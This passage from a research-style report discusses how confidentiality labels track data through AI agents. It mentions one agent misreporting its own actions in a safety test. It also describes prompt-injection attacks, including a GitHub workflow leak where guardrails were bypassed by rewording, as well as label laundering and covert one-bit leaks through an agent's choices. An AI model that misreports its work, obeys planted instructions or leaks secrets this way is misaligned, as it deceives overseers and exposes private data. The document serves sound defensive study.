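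Any rule that accounts for quantity needs a threshold. In a hypothetical case from the chapter, the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It's unclear how to label a list of 23 locations, or of 499. An agent that adds facts to a file one at a time would have no obvious point at which to raise the label.

The jigsaw argument has limited use for web pages, because a company cannot restrict an annual report that anyone can download. But the argument supports publishing the variant A brief. A competitor can read the same reports and write a similar comparison, so keeping the brief secret protects little unless it contains something the competitor lacks.

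Courts have disagreed about whether unclassified items can form a classified collection. The chapter describes a 1982 case in which a reporter requested readiness ratings for the US Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation treated a single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release the full set, reasoning that different people could otherwise request the ratings one by one. An appeals court reversed the decision and accepted that the collection was classified, largely out of deference to the Army.

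In a 1978 case, a court let the National Security Council withhold a chronological list of its memoranda, including those with unclassified titles. The chronological order could show what the government was worried about at a given time, which no single title revealed. The court left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

### Mosaics and practical obscurity

The mosaic theory is the legal argument that harmless facts can combine to reveal a secret. US agencies use it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies have used it to make claims that nobody can disprove and that invite abuse. He finds that they relied on it more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001 and urges courts to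 examine such claims more closely.

The same criticism applies to companies, which could claim that almost any brief might fill a gap in what a competitor knows. A company that uses this argument to withhold a brief made from public sources should therefore be able to name the conclusion a reader could draw and the harm that would follow, as the US order requires officials to do.

Privacy law offers a different reason to protect compilations. In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists requested one person's FBI rap sheet, which combines information from local, state and federal agencies about the person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could withhold it even though parts of such records are public. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee* explains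 that the Court saw rap sheets as compilations of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information" and recognised a privacy interest in their "practical obscurity".

The ruling limits what the government must disclose and doesn't stop private individuals from compiling public records. But practical obscurity depends on how much work a search takes, and agents can do much of that work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested this with profiles of people whose identities were known. A language model removed details that directly identified them, and an agent then received a description of each person and tried to identify them by searching the web. The study concludes that agents can do this without human help. People who take care to remain anonymous may leave fewer clues than these edited profiles did, but the test shows how an agent can derive private information from public sources.

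Data protection laws differ on whether personal information stays protected once it is public. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no general exemption for public data, so a company covered by it that compiles profiles of people from public web pages still needs a legal basis and usually has to inform those people. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers lawfully available government records, as well as information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. A brief that profiles the suppliers' directors could therefore create more legal duties in Europe than in California, even if the agent used the same pages.

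### A map made from public information

Sean Gorman's doctoral research at George Mason University is a well-known example of a sensitive product made from public sources. He mapped US infrastructure, including the fibre-optic networks that businesses depend on. According to the university's *On the Map*, none of the information was classified, but people worried that the work could show where the infrastructure might break down. The *Washington Post* reported in *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* (2003) that companies wanted to seize the work and government officials wanted to suppress it.

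A join of the labels on Gorman's sources would have labelled the map public. The current compilation rule might not have covered it either. Weaknesses in infrastructure are among the order's eight categories, but a student's independent research would normally be outside the government's control. Other researchers later built a map of long-distance fibre routes in the US from network providers' maps and public records, which supports the argument that others can assemble the same pieces. But Gorman's work also worried people because it identified where a failure would matter.

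### The request as a source

In variant D, the analyst's request reveals that the company plans to acquire one of the suppliers. This is easy to confuse with the mosaic problem, because the brief could hint at the plan using only public facts. A definition from Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, helps to separate the two. Let I be the user's instruction, o₁ to oₙ the results that the tools return, and S a sensitive conclusion. Write ⊢ for "supports with high confidence". A true case of aggregation requires that

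(I, {oᵢ}) ⊬ S for every single result oᵢ

(I, M) ⊢ S for some set M of at least two results

In one example, an agent prepares a user's expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete agreements. The report it sends to the user's manager suggests that the user is looking for another job, though no single record supports that conclusion.

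Qiao and colleagues found that six models disclosed sensitive conclusions in an average of 88.6% of cases across 1,000 synthetic tasks. The researchers designed every task to make a sensitive inference possible, and many of the tools contained the user's private data, so this figure does not measure how often public sources combine to reveal private information.

Variant D does not fit the definition because the agent learned of the planned acquisition from the analyst's instruction alone, rather than inferring it from annual reports. The join can handle this case if the request has the right label.

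With the default label that Costa and colleagues give requests, the variant D brief would be public, just like the variant A brief. If the company labels the request confidential instead, the calculation becomes

(H, T) ⊔ (L, U) = (H, U)

The brief now fails the confidentiality check for a public post, even though the agent read only public pages. This result doesn't require a model to detect the hint in the passage about share ownership.

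Lists of permitted readers make the result more precise. If only the analyst and the deal team may know about the acquisition, the brief's label is

everyone ∩ {analyst, deal team} = {analyst, deal team}

The agent can email the brief to the deal team but not to a buyer in the purchasing department. A location rule would also keep the brief off the public page but would let the buyer open it in a shared workspace.

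FIDES can't hide the request in a variable the way it can hide the price list, because the planner has to read the request to plan the task. Any instructions the planner then writes for the quarantined model are confidential too, and so is the brief.

### What search queries reveal

The agent's first web search is also confidential, because the model writes the query in response to a confidential request. If the company applies the confidentiality check to web searches, the agent cannot search, but exempting them could let the agent reveal the plan to the search provider before it starts writing the brief.

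There is a risk that public sources will add up to private material. For example, an agent might search for one supplier's largest shareholders, then for change-of-control clauses in its debt, and then for the rules on notifying regulators about a merger. Each query could have an ordinary explanation, but together they suggest an acquisition.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures what an observer can learn from an agent's web queries alone. Most of its 1,001 research tasks require the agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. A second model saw only the web queries, in order, and tried to infer the questions the agent was researching, the answers to specific questions about the private documents, and, when given no questions, facts from those documents.

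In one example, the agent searches twice for a grocery company's traffic growth in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private document. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent searches for something else that was 15%. An observer who sees all three queries can infer the company's growth rate.

Models of different sizes and from different developers often leaked information at all three levels. Gurung and colleagues also trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. The leak rates below count tasks in which the observer fully or partly recovered a private fact:

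| Version of the model | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to complete tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for task completion and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the model only to complete tasks made it search more, which gave the observer more queries to analyze. The version with privacy training still searched more than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries instead of 42.9%. Telling the original model to be careful reduced leaks to 25.5%, mostly because it made fewer web searches.

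These rates depend partly on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, the leak rate was 52.0% for the original model and 14.3% for the version trained for privacy. The observer also saw all the queries from a single task, with no unrelated searches mixed in, which a real observer might not. Only four of the 1,001 tasks relied on the web alone, so the rates don't apply directly to a supplier brief.

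The remedies may also help less in variant D. An agent can leave its own company's name out of a query, but it can hardly research a supplier without naming the supplier. The search provider may also know which company is asking from its account or network address, information the observer in this experiment did not have. A better precaution would be to download the annual reports of every listed company in the industry and have the agent search the copies, so that queries about the acquisition target stay inside the company.

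### Whether every output becomes confidential

One objection to labelling requests is that almost every request reveals something about the company, if only what it is interested in. If the company therefore labels all requests confidential, every brief becomes confidential too. Briefs would then get the same label under the source view as under the location view, and the variant A brief could no longer start out public.

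This is a good objection to labelling all requests the same way, but the two requests differ. In variant A, the analyst asks for a comparison of three suppliers to publish. The published brief would reveal most of what the request contains, so labelling the request public would expose little else. In variant D, the request includes a fact that the company does not intend to publish.

To separate the task from the secret, the analyst would have to leave the acquisition out of the session and make a neutral request, which the company could label public. Asking for the comparison in one message and explaining the acquisition in another would not help, because the planner would still have both in its context.

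Even then, the secret could affect the brief. If the analyst asks for a long section on share ownership because of the planned acquisition, that choice of topic puts a hint in the brief. Software can't track what the analyst knows but doesn't type. Labelling the neutral request public amounts to a human judgement that it is safe to disclose, and the company has to decide who may make that judgement.

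People will often forget to label their requests, so the default matters. A public default risks releasing the variant D brief, while a more restrictive one only delays the variant A brief. If a company's staff discuss unpublished plans with agents, the safer default is probably to let all employees read requests but nobody outside. Briefs could then circulate within the company, and staff could restrict sensitive requests further. A brief would start as internal, as the location view recommends, but the deal team could still keep its brief from the rest of the company.

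### Extracts, selections and analyses

How much a brief adds to its public sources depends on what kind of work the agent did. The chapter on compilations separates collections that anyone could assemble mechanically from those that need expertise, either to choose the material or to comment on it. For the supplier brief, it helps to treat choosing and commenting separately:

| Type of work | Example | What it adds to the sources |
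|---|---|---|
| Mechanical extract | Revenue of every company in a stock index | A convenient arrangement |
| Selection | Revenue of the three suppliers the analyst chose | Which companies and facts matter to the company |
| Original analysis | A ranking of the three, with reasons | Conclusions and the criteria behind them |

A mechanical extract can usually keep the public label of its sources. The exceptions are collections that are sensitive because they are complete, such as a full list of missile silos or a person's entire criminal record.

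A selection reveals something even if the agent copies every word from a public page. If 40 listed companies make the part the analyst needs, the brief shows which of 9,880 possible sets of three the company is considering. That information came from the request, so a correct label on the request would protect it.

An original analysis can contain conclusions that appear in none of its sources, and trade secret law recognises that such conclusions can be valuable. In a 1965 case that *Classification of Compilations of Information* quotes, a US appeals court held that a trade secret can consist entirely of parts in the public domain if their unique combination gives a competitive advantage. A combination of widely known practices doesn't qualify unless it contributes something new.

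It's less clear that an agent's analysis meets this standard. If the request is public and the model is generally available, a competitor could ask the same question and probably get a similar ranking. The private part is more likely to be the company's criteria, such as how much it would pay for faster delivery. The agent would get these from the request or from internal files, both of which can have labels.

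The effort of compiling the facts is also a weaker reason for secrecy than it used to be, because an agent can collect three companies' annual reports in minutes, and a competitor's agent can do the same. The chapter rejects an exception for unclassified compilations that took substantial effort. One possible benchmark for that effort was 15 person-years, a figure from the Manhattan Project.

Labels on the request and on internal files therefore cover most of what the company would want to protect in a supplier brief, but not harm that arises from the public facts themselves. Suppose the analyst asks an agent to find out who writes an anonymous blog about one of the suppliers. If the request is harmless to disclose and every page is public, the join would label the answer public. A person or a program would have to examine the answer to recognise that it exposes someone's identity.

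## Whether the record of sources can be trusted

A join is only as reliable as its record of sources. If the record omits the internal price list, the variant B brief is labeled public and passes the confidentiality check for a public post. An attacker might try to cause this kind of label laundering, and would not have to defeat the check itself.

### Stated and recorded provenance

How serious this is depends on who writes the record. The agent can state the provenance, for example by ending a brief with "Sources: three annual reports" or by tagging a file as web research. Or software outside the model can record it, as FIDES does, by logging each tool result as it arrives and working out the label.

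An agent can easily give a wrong account of its sources. It may forget one, or an attacker may plant an instruction to leave one out. The agent may also misreport its own actions, as one did in the two safety institutes' refund test. A company that set sensitivity labels from such reports would sometimes publish its secrets even without an attack.

With recorded provenance, an attacker who fully controls the model can still choose which tools it calls, but cannot remove the price list from the log once the agent has opened it. This suggests testing any labelling system by asking whether a hijacked agent could give its own output a less restrictive label. If it could, the provenance is stated rather than recorded, even if the format looks official.

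*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent whose planner writes a short note on what each result means and why the task needs it. Later requests use these notes to find stored results, but a separate program sets the confidentiality and integrity labels. A misleading note could therefore lead the agent to the wrong file, but it would not change the file's label.

An incomplete record does less damage if every brief starts as Confidential and the record can only raise the label, because a missing source then can't make the brief public.

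### Missing sources

A complete join would combine the labels of everything that could have influenced the brief, including the price list, but real software can only join the labels it has. A source goes missing only if the agent uses a tool whose output nobody labelled, or reaches the data by a route the software doesn't monitor, such as a command that copies a file.

Mathematical proof does not close this gap. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents, and prove that labels spread correctly through every program written in it. They checked the proofs by computer, using the language Lean. But LLMbda treats any value without a label as public and trusted, so an unlabelled price list would cause the brief to be labelled public, as it would under the default in Microsoft's Agent Framework.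 Garby and colleagues accept this limit and rely on the tool developer to label sources correctly and keep checks at the sinks.

SPA also requires each tool to have a policy that includes a minimum label for the tool's results, so data from a price database can be labeled confidential even when the query is public. People still have to write those policies, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that a wrong one can let an unsafe flow through.

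### Copies that lose their label

Under a complete join, a copy has the same label as the original. The copy can lose that label only in a step the software doesn't track, such as a .csv export from Power BI.

Ordinary operations can lose the record that a value is untrusted. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL, the research system that tracks individual values. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL treated the value as trusted. CaMeL's developers built it specifically to track labels, so less specialised software probably has more gaps of this kind.

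A spreadsheet may have a public label as a whole but contain one confidential cell. Before LLMbda sends a value to the model, it collects every label inside the value and joins them into the label of the whole conversation. The model receives plain text, but anything it writes afterwards carries the cell's restriction.

A copy can also receive a trusted label it shouldn't have. When an agent saves the variant C brief in a private repository, for example, GitHub's server labels it trusted. A complete join would have kept the brief untrusted, but the server assigns a new label based on location instead of restoring the old one.

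### Private text in a file marked as web research

Variants B and C can occur in the same session. Suppose the agent opens the price list and then reads a page with a planted instruction. It follows the instruction and writes the prices into a notes file, which is labeled Public because it began as a collection of web pages. Another agent later publishes the notes.

A complete join stops this when the agent writes to the file. The text comes from a context labelled (H, U), so the software must raise the file's label to match or, if the label is fixed, refuse the write. It can do either without recognising the planted instruction or understanding the text.

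The planted instruction gives the attacker influence over the agent's actions, but laundering the prices also requires a flaw in the labelling, where the file's label depends on something other than what the agent wrote into it. The label might come from the folder, the file's name, or a tag that the agent can edit. A person may also have chosen the label earlier, and the software won't replace it, which is how Snowflake treats manual tags.

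### Facts from memory and training

The agent can also use a fact that it didn't read in the current session. When the fact comes from notes the agent saved in an earlier session, a complete join includes its label only if the memory system saved the label with the text.

Facts from training are harder to track. If the company has trained its own version of a model on its purchasing files, the model might output what the company pays for a bearing even though the session log lists only web pages. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is public and trusted, so FIDES would label the brief (L, U).

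The theory does offer a remedy, which is to count the model as a source. A model trained on confidential files would have the label (H, T), and the brief would then be

(H, T) ⊔ (L, U) = (H, U)

Everything this model wrote would be confidential, so the company would need a different model for work it wanted to publish.

Facts that a model recalls from training are a smaller risk to confidentiality when anyone can use the model, because a competitor could ask it the same question. They can still make the record of sources misleading. A reader who sees three annual reports in the record may assume that every figure came from them, when one came from the model's training and is two years out of date.

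### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. Suppose it has prepared two drafts of the brief from web pages, and FIDES holds both in variables with public labels. The agent then opens the price list. If the company pays supplier K more than €4 for a bearing, the agent posts draft 1, and otherwise it posts draft 2. Neither draft mentions a price, but the choice between them leaks one bit of information, because anyone who knows the rule can tell from the published draft whether the price is above €4.

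FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which allows this leak. Explicit secrecy compares the results of running the same tool calls on two versions of the company's data with different prices. The call "post draft 1" puts draft 1 on the public page in both versions, and "post draft 2" puts draft 2 there in both. Both calls pass the test because it never compares one call with the other.

Noninterference is a stronger property that does make this comparison. Write run(d) for the outcome of the whole session, including the agent's choice of which tools to call. Noninterference requires that

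if d₁ ≈ d₂, then run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

where ≈ again means that the public parts match. Let the price be €4.12 in d₁ and €3.90 in d₂. The first session leaves draft 1 on the public page and the second leaves draft 2, so noninterference fails.

FIDES misses the leak because its confidentiality check uses the label of each piece of data the agent sends. The draft is labeled public, even though the agent chose it in a confidential context. To catch the leak, a join would have to cover the decision to post as well as the text.

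Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker property. They argue that noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from writing anything public after it had read anything confidential. They add that web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, made the same compromise.

Whether that compromise is acceptable depends on how many bits can leak. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify any price up to €10.23 to the nearest cent. An agent is unlikely to encode a price this way by accident, so the main danger is an attacker who controls the planner's decisions and can make the agent repeat them. FIDES makes such an attack difficult by keeping web text out of the planner's context.

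### The criticism of FIDES

Garby and colleagues object to FIDES partly because it ignores this kind of leak. They also criticise an option that lets the answer to a question with a limited set of possible answers pass a check because it carries little information. For instance, an answer chosen from eight options carries at most three bits. Costa and colleagues left this option off in their tests. Garby and colleagues consider each exception defensible, but argue that an auditor looking at a single run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak.

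They add that the guarantee applies only to one fixed design of agent loop. It also assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input, which real models often don't do.

These criticisms of the guarantee are fair, but they matter less for the variant B brief. The most likely leak there is a ranking that the model wrote after reading the price list, and FIDES catches it by giving the model's reply the labels of everything in its context.

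LLMbda labels decisions as well as data. It keeps a "program-counter label" for the information that determined which step runs next, and applies that label to whatever the step produces. If a confidential value would cause a program to add a message to a public conversation, LLMbda stops the program.

Even this leaves a small leak, because an observer may learn something from the program stopping. Garby and colleagues therefore prove a termination-insensitive guarantee, meaning that a secret may affect whether a program finishes, but not the public results of a program that does. They also allow for randomness in a model's replies by comparing the probabilities of different results.

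Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's label tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop that the labels do not cover. Each attempt leaks one bit by revealing whether the policy blocked it, so repeated attempts could extract a whole secret. In a separate flaw, CaMeL updates a variable's label only in the branch of a program that runs. A value can therefore stay labeled public when a confidential condition caused the program to skip a step that would have changed it.

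Their own agent, Randori, avoids the retry problem by writing a program for the task and correcting it against artificial data. Only the finished program runs on the real data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 75% of runs, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its checks on. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are wide.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both were in the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program had endorsed the file, meaning it declared untrusted data to be trusted. Garby and colleagues call this laundering, and when they removed the ability to endorse data, the attack failed. They also prove that endorsement cannot release a secret, because it changes only the integrity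 label.

### How SPA labels decisions and stored results

SPA checks an agent's complete plan before any tool runs. For each request, the planner writes the plan without seeing any tool results. The plan can contain only six kinds of step, including tool calls, branches and loops, so the checker can determine what each step depends on.

At a branch, the checker takes the label of the data in the condition and joins it to every step on both sides. A loop works the same way, using the label of the list that it goes through. In the example with two drafts, the request is (L, T) and the condition depends on the price list, so the decision has the label

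(L, T) ⊔ (H, T) = (H, T)

Posting either draft then involves

(H, T) ⊔ (L, U) = (H, U)

The public page accepts only public data, so the checker rejects the plan. This happens before the agent opens the price list, so the rejection reveals nothing about the price. A later failure could still reveal something about it, because SPA also stops when a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format, and that may depend on confidential data.

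SPA applies the same labels to results it keeps between requests. Suppose the agent uses the price list to compare the suppliers on Monday. SPA stores the comparison, its label (H, U) and the planner's note describing its contents. On Tuesday, the analyst asks the agent to publish the comparison. The planner sees only the note, and its plan retrieves the comparison by reference. The label comes back with the comparison, so the checker rejects the public post.

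Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own extension of it, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request per task | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request per task | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests per task | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
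| Several requests per task | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Very few attacks succeeded even with the checks off, because the planner had fixed the plan before the agent read any hostile text. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much protection the labels add. Girrens and Wang also note that this attack rarely tests delayed attacks, in which planted text stays in storage until a later request. In two of the successes with the checks on, AgentDojo counted the attack as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

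The tests are more informative about storage. With label checks on, later requests retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of cases where one was available. An agent can therefore reuse its earlier work without showing the stored text to the planner.

### Tracking files and processes

The systems above can label only what passes through tools they know about. A coding agent can also start other programs, and those programs may keep running after the agent has finished. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, move the record into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles file and network access for every program on the computer. AgentLoupe works as follows:

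1. It reads the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where they pass through the encryption library as plain text.
2. It gives each new prompt a number and attaches that number to the part of the program that sent it.
3. When that program starts another program, the new one inherits the number. When it writes a file, the number stays with the file, and any program that later opens the file receives it. Network connections pass the number on in a similar way.

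This works without changes to the agent, which has no part in writing the record. If a command copies the price list into a new file, that file gets a number that can be traced to the model exchange that prompted the command.

These numbers identify the exchange behind an action, but they don't record whether the data was confidential. Sensitivity labels combine in a join, but when a new prompt arrives, a new number replaces the old one and AgentLoupe logs a link between the two. To find every source of a brief, a company would have to follow those links and supply the sensitivity labels itself. AgentLoupe only records what happened, so it would not stop a public post.

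Bao and colleagues measured how much longer Claude Code took on three jobs with AgentLoupe running. It took 4.5% longer to study a code repository, 8.0% longer to write code and 7.7% longer to compile it. These delays seem acceptable, though each figure is an average of only five runs.

The evidence that the tracking works comes from two case studies. In one, an agent set up a scheduled job that ran after the agent had closed. In the other, one session wrote an instruction into a project file, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe traced both actions back to the original exchange with the model. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a link or creates a false one. False links are a concern because many programs open the same files, and a number that spreads too freely would connect almost everything on the computer.

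### Tracing influence through the model

The kernel can record that the agent sent the price list to a model, but not whether the list affected the reply. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to answer that question with NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after a task is over. To find out whether the price list influenced the brief, it would take three steps:

1. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and retrieved, including in earlier sessions.
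2. It compares the brief with the price list. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, both overall and passage by passage.
3. If it finds no match, it replaces the price list in the log with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the answer is no, it counts the list as an influence.

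The last step could detect the leak through the choice of draft, which leaves no trace in the text.

Cai and colleagues built a test of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, a source was meant to influence the agent's final action, and in the other half it was not. They compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES:

| Method | Influences found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
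|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, and FIDES had 0.522. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of influences found.

The false alarms from FIDES are expected, since a cautious join treats everything the agent read as something that could have influenced the result. Its 92 misses are more surprising. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of the misses. That looks more like a problem connecting FIDES to those frameworks than a weakness in joins.

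Cai and colleagues also say that FIDES cannot detect when a source changes which tool the agent calls, and that it loses track of data between sessions. But in Costa and colleagues' design, each tool call has the label of the context that produced it, and stored data keeps its label. The test is good evidence that NeuroTaint can trace influence, but much weaker evidence that a complete join would miss it.

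Of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, ten involved text that agents had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from storage, and three involved a source's influence on a decision. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that only shared a topic with the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge. NeuroTaint therefore doesn't solve the problem of facts from training either, since it sometimes attributes them to a source.

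A miss rate of 6.5% may be fine for an audit, but that rate is risky when deciding whether to make a brief public. Attackers could also target the cases NeuroTaint handles worst, such as repeated paraphrase. The audit needs little time or computation, taking an average of 0.25 seconds for each unit of the agent's work, plus about 457 tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) each time it queries a model about a decision.

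### A leak from private repositories on GitHub

In 2026, researchers at the security company Noma showed that an agent could move private data to a public place without any laundering. Levi's *GitLost* describes the flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. An outsider could post an issue (a bug report or request) in an organisation's public repository, and instructions in the issue could make the agent fetch data from its private repositories. The agent then revealed the data in a public comment (InfoQ, *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, 2026).

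According to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Leak Private Data Without Hacking*, Noma disclosed the flaw on 6 July. The agent's job was to read an issue and reply to it, but it could read every repository in the organisation. GitHub had guardrails against such instructions, and Noma's researchers got past them by trying different wordings. Kiteworks sells access controls for agents, so it has an interest in blaming the agent's broad access, but the facts it gives support that explanation.

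The issue was public and untrusted, while the private file was confidential and, under the labels that GitHub's server uses, trusted. Their join is

(L, U) ⊔ (H, T) = (H, U)

The labelling rules would have treated the leak, and the agent's normal work, as follows:

| Rule | Comment containing the private file | Ordinary reply to a public issue |
|---|---|---|
| Label the comment by where it appears | Allowed, because the repository is public | Allowed |
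| Label it by the sources the agent states | Allowed if the agent omits the private file | Allowed |
| Join the confidentiality labels and check them before posting | Blocked | Allowed if the agent has read nothing private |
| Require a trusted context for every comment | Blocked | Blocked, because a stranger wrote the issue |

Of these rules, only the confidentiality join stops the leak and still lets the agent do its job. It would have worked no matter how the attacker phrased the instruction. But it would also block a harmless reply if the agent had consulted private code to write it, unless someone approved the reply.

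GitHub's secrecy tags would also block the comment if GitHub enforced them. A simpler fix is to give the agent access only to the repository it works on. Kiteworks reports that Noma's first recommendation was to limit permissions to what the task requires.

GitHub responded by updating its documentation, but when Noma published its findings, it said the underlying design flaw remained. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). By default, agents now have read-only access, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), these protections do not cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission. Read-only access alone would not prevent this kind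 of leak, because the agent only has to read the private file and have its reply posted.

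## What over-labelling costs and whether finer tracking reduces it

The join that would have stopped the GitHub leak would also have blocked some harmless replies. One such block does little harm. But a join can only add restrictions, so every file the agent writes after reading something confidential becomes another confidential source, a problem known as label creep. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion, every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

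### How far one file's label spreads

Suppose the agent in variant B makes 20 tool calls in a single context and opens the internal price list at call 5. Calls 5 to 20 then happen in a confidential state, which is 16 of 20 calls, or 80%. If the agent opens the list last, only one call does, or 5%. For a session of n calls in which the agent opens the list at call k, the share is

(n − k + 1) / n

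If the agent opens several confidential files, only the first one matters, and it tends to come early. With s confidential files opened at random points in the session, the average share is

(n + 1)/n × s/(s + 1)

For 20 calls, that gives 52.5% with one confidential file, 84% with four and 95% with ten. An agent can therefore avoid much of the label creep by doing its public work first. If it researches, writes and posts the brief before it opens the price list, the list's label doesn't reach the post.

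These shares measure how far the label spreads, but not how much work fails. An agent in a confidential state can still save a draft in the company's workspace or email a colleague who is allowed to read the list. Over-labelling makes work fail at sinks such as public posts, messages to outsiders and, if the company checks them, web searches.

Label creep can also persist after a session ends. The command line that Kim and colleagues built stores one label for each file's entire contents. If an agent adds a single confidential price to a long file of public notes, the whole file becomes confidential, and so does any later command that reads it. The tool also assigns one label to each network address, so a site's public and private pages get the same label.

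Over-labelling was a problem before most of the theory existed. In 1969 Clark Weissman described the high-water mark, a rule under which a file took on the highest classification that its user had open at the time. Someone writing a Secret report could make an unclassified dictionary Secret by looking up a word in it. Over time, everything drifted towards the top level. Some military computers avoid the drift by starting at that level, in a mode called "system high", which is close to the location view. Staff treat every file as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive data on the machine, and an unclassified file can leave only after a person has reviewed it.

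### How many of the labels are unnecessary

Finer tracking can remove only the labels inherited from sources that did not affect the output, so its value depends on how common those sources are. In a test of influence tracing by Cai and colleagues, 140 scenarios contained a source that had no effect on the agent's final action. Their version of FIDES flagged 94 of these scenarios, while their own tool, NeuroTaint, flagged one. But the researchers wrote the scenarios to include irrelevant sources, so the results don't measure how often such sources appear in ordinary sessions.

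*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in real software, drawn from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. In these prompts, a program fills gaps in a template with data such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Only 12% to 14% of those inputs had no visible effect on the model's output, which suggests that a full join is right about most inputs.

The figure is probably too low for agents. A programmer who adds a placeholder to a template usually expects the model to use whatever fills it, but an agent's context also fills up with search results and files that turned out not to matter. The true share for a supplier brief could be anywhere between the two estimates.

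### Dividing the work among agents

A company can limit label creep without finer tracking by splitting a task among several agents, so that the price list's label reaches only some of their contexts. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how well this works.

Their simulation does not include a language model. Each task is a random set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and the simulation divides the calls among the agents at random. Certain calls introduce a confidential label. The label follows the data to every agent that receives it, including any agent that merely passes it on, and agents never lose a label once they have it. Gregory and colleagues then calculate

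utility loss = high-sensitivity tool calls / all tool calls

where a high-sensitivity call is one that introduces the confidential label or runs in a context that already has it. This is the same share as in the 20-call session. They also calculate an excess loss by subtracting the loss in an ideal network, which has a direct link between any two agents that must exchange results and no other links.

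They compared this ideal with nine other networks:

- a mesh, where every agent has a link to every other
- a ring, where each agent has two neighbours
- a star, where messages go through a coordinator
- a hierarchy, where messages go through managers and a supervisor
- five networks with random links.

The main comparison used five working agents, tasks of 20 calls and ten million simulated runs per network. With four confidential calls in each task, the excess loss was about five percentage points for the star, four for the hierarchy and three for the ring. The mesh matched the ideal. In a star, a confidential price has to pass through the coordinator, which can then spread the label to agents that did not need the price.

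Utility loss tended to be lower in denser networks, which have a larger share of their possible links. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that every denser network had a lower loss. The result comes from only nine networks, but the mechanism is clear enough, because fewer agents handle data on behalf of others when more of them are linked directly.

Denser networks give the company more links to monitor. Increasing the number of agents from five to 20 reduced utility loss, but in a mesh it also raises the number of links from 10 to 190. Grouping the sensitive tools adds less monitoring. Utility loss fell in every network when Gregory and colleagues gave the confidential calls to particular agents instead of scattering them. For the supplier brief, this would mean using one agent for the price database and another for reading the web and writing. However,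 grouping widened the gap between the ideal layout and the others, so it works best when the agents can also communicate directly.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss and that systems will also need declassification. The simulation's assumptions partly guarantee this conclusion. Labels can only rise, and each confidential call counts as a loss, so a task with four confidential calls out of 20 has a loss of at least 20% in any network. By comparison, moving from a star to a mesh network reduces the loss by about five percentage points.

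The simulation is useful for deciding which layout spreads labels least. It cannot show how many real tasks would fail, because its sinks never refuse data and its agents never change their plans to avoid a label. It also omits declassification, so it cannot show how much that would recover. Gregory and colleagues plan to measure real workloads next.

An agent can also isolate a confidential file, such as a price list, without a permanent team of other agents. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts a temporary branch with a copy of its context. The branch opens the file, takes on the file's label and returns an answer from a fixed set, such as yes or no. The main session keeps its original label. The answer has its own label, so sending it to someone who isn't allowed to read the file requires separate approval.

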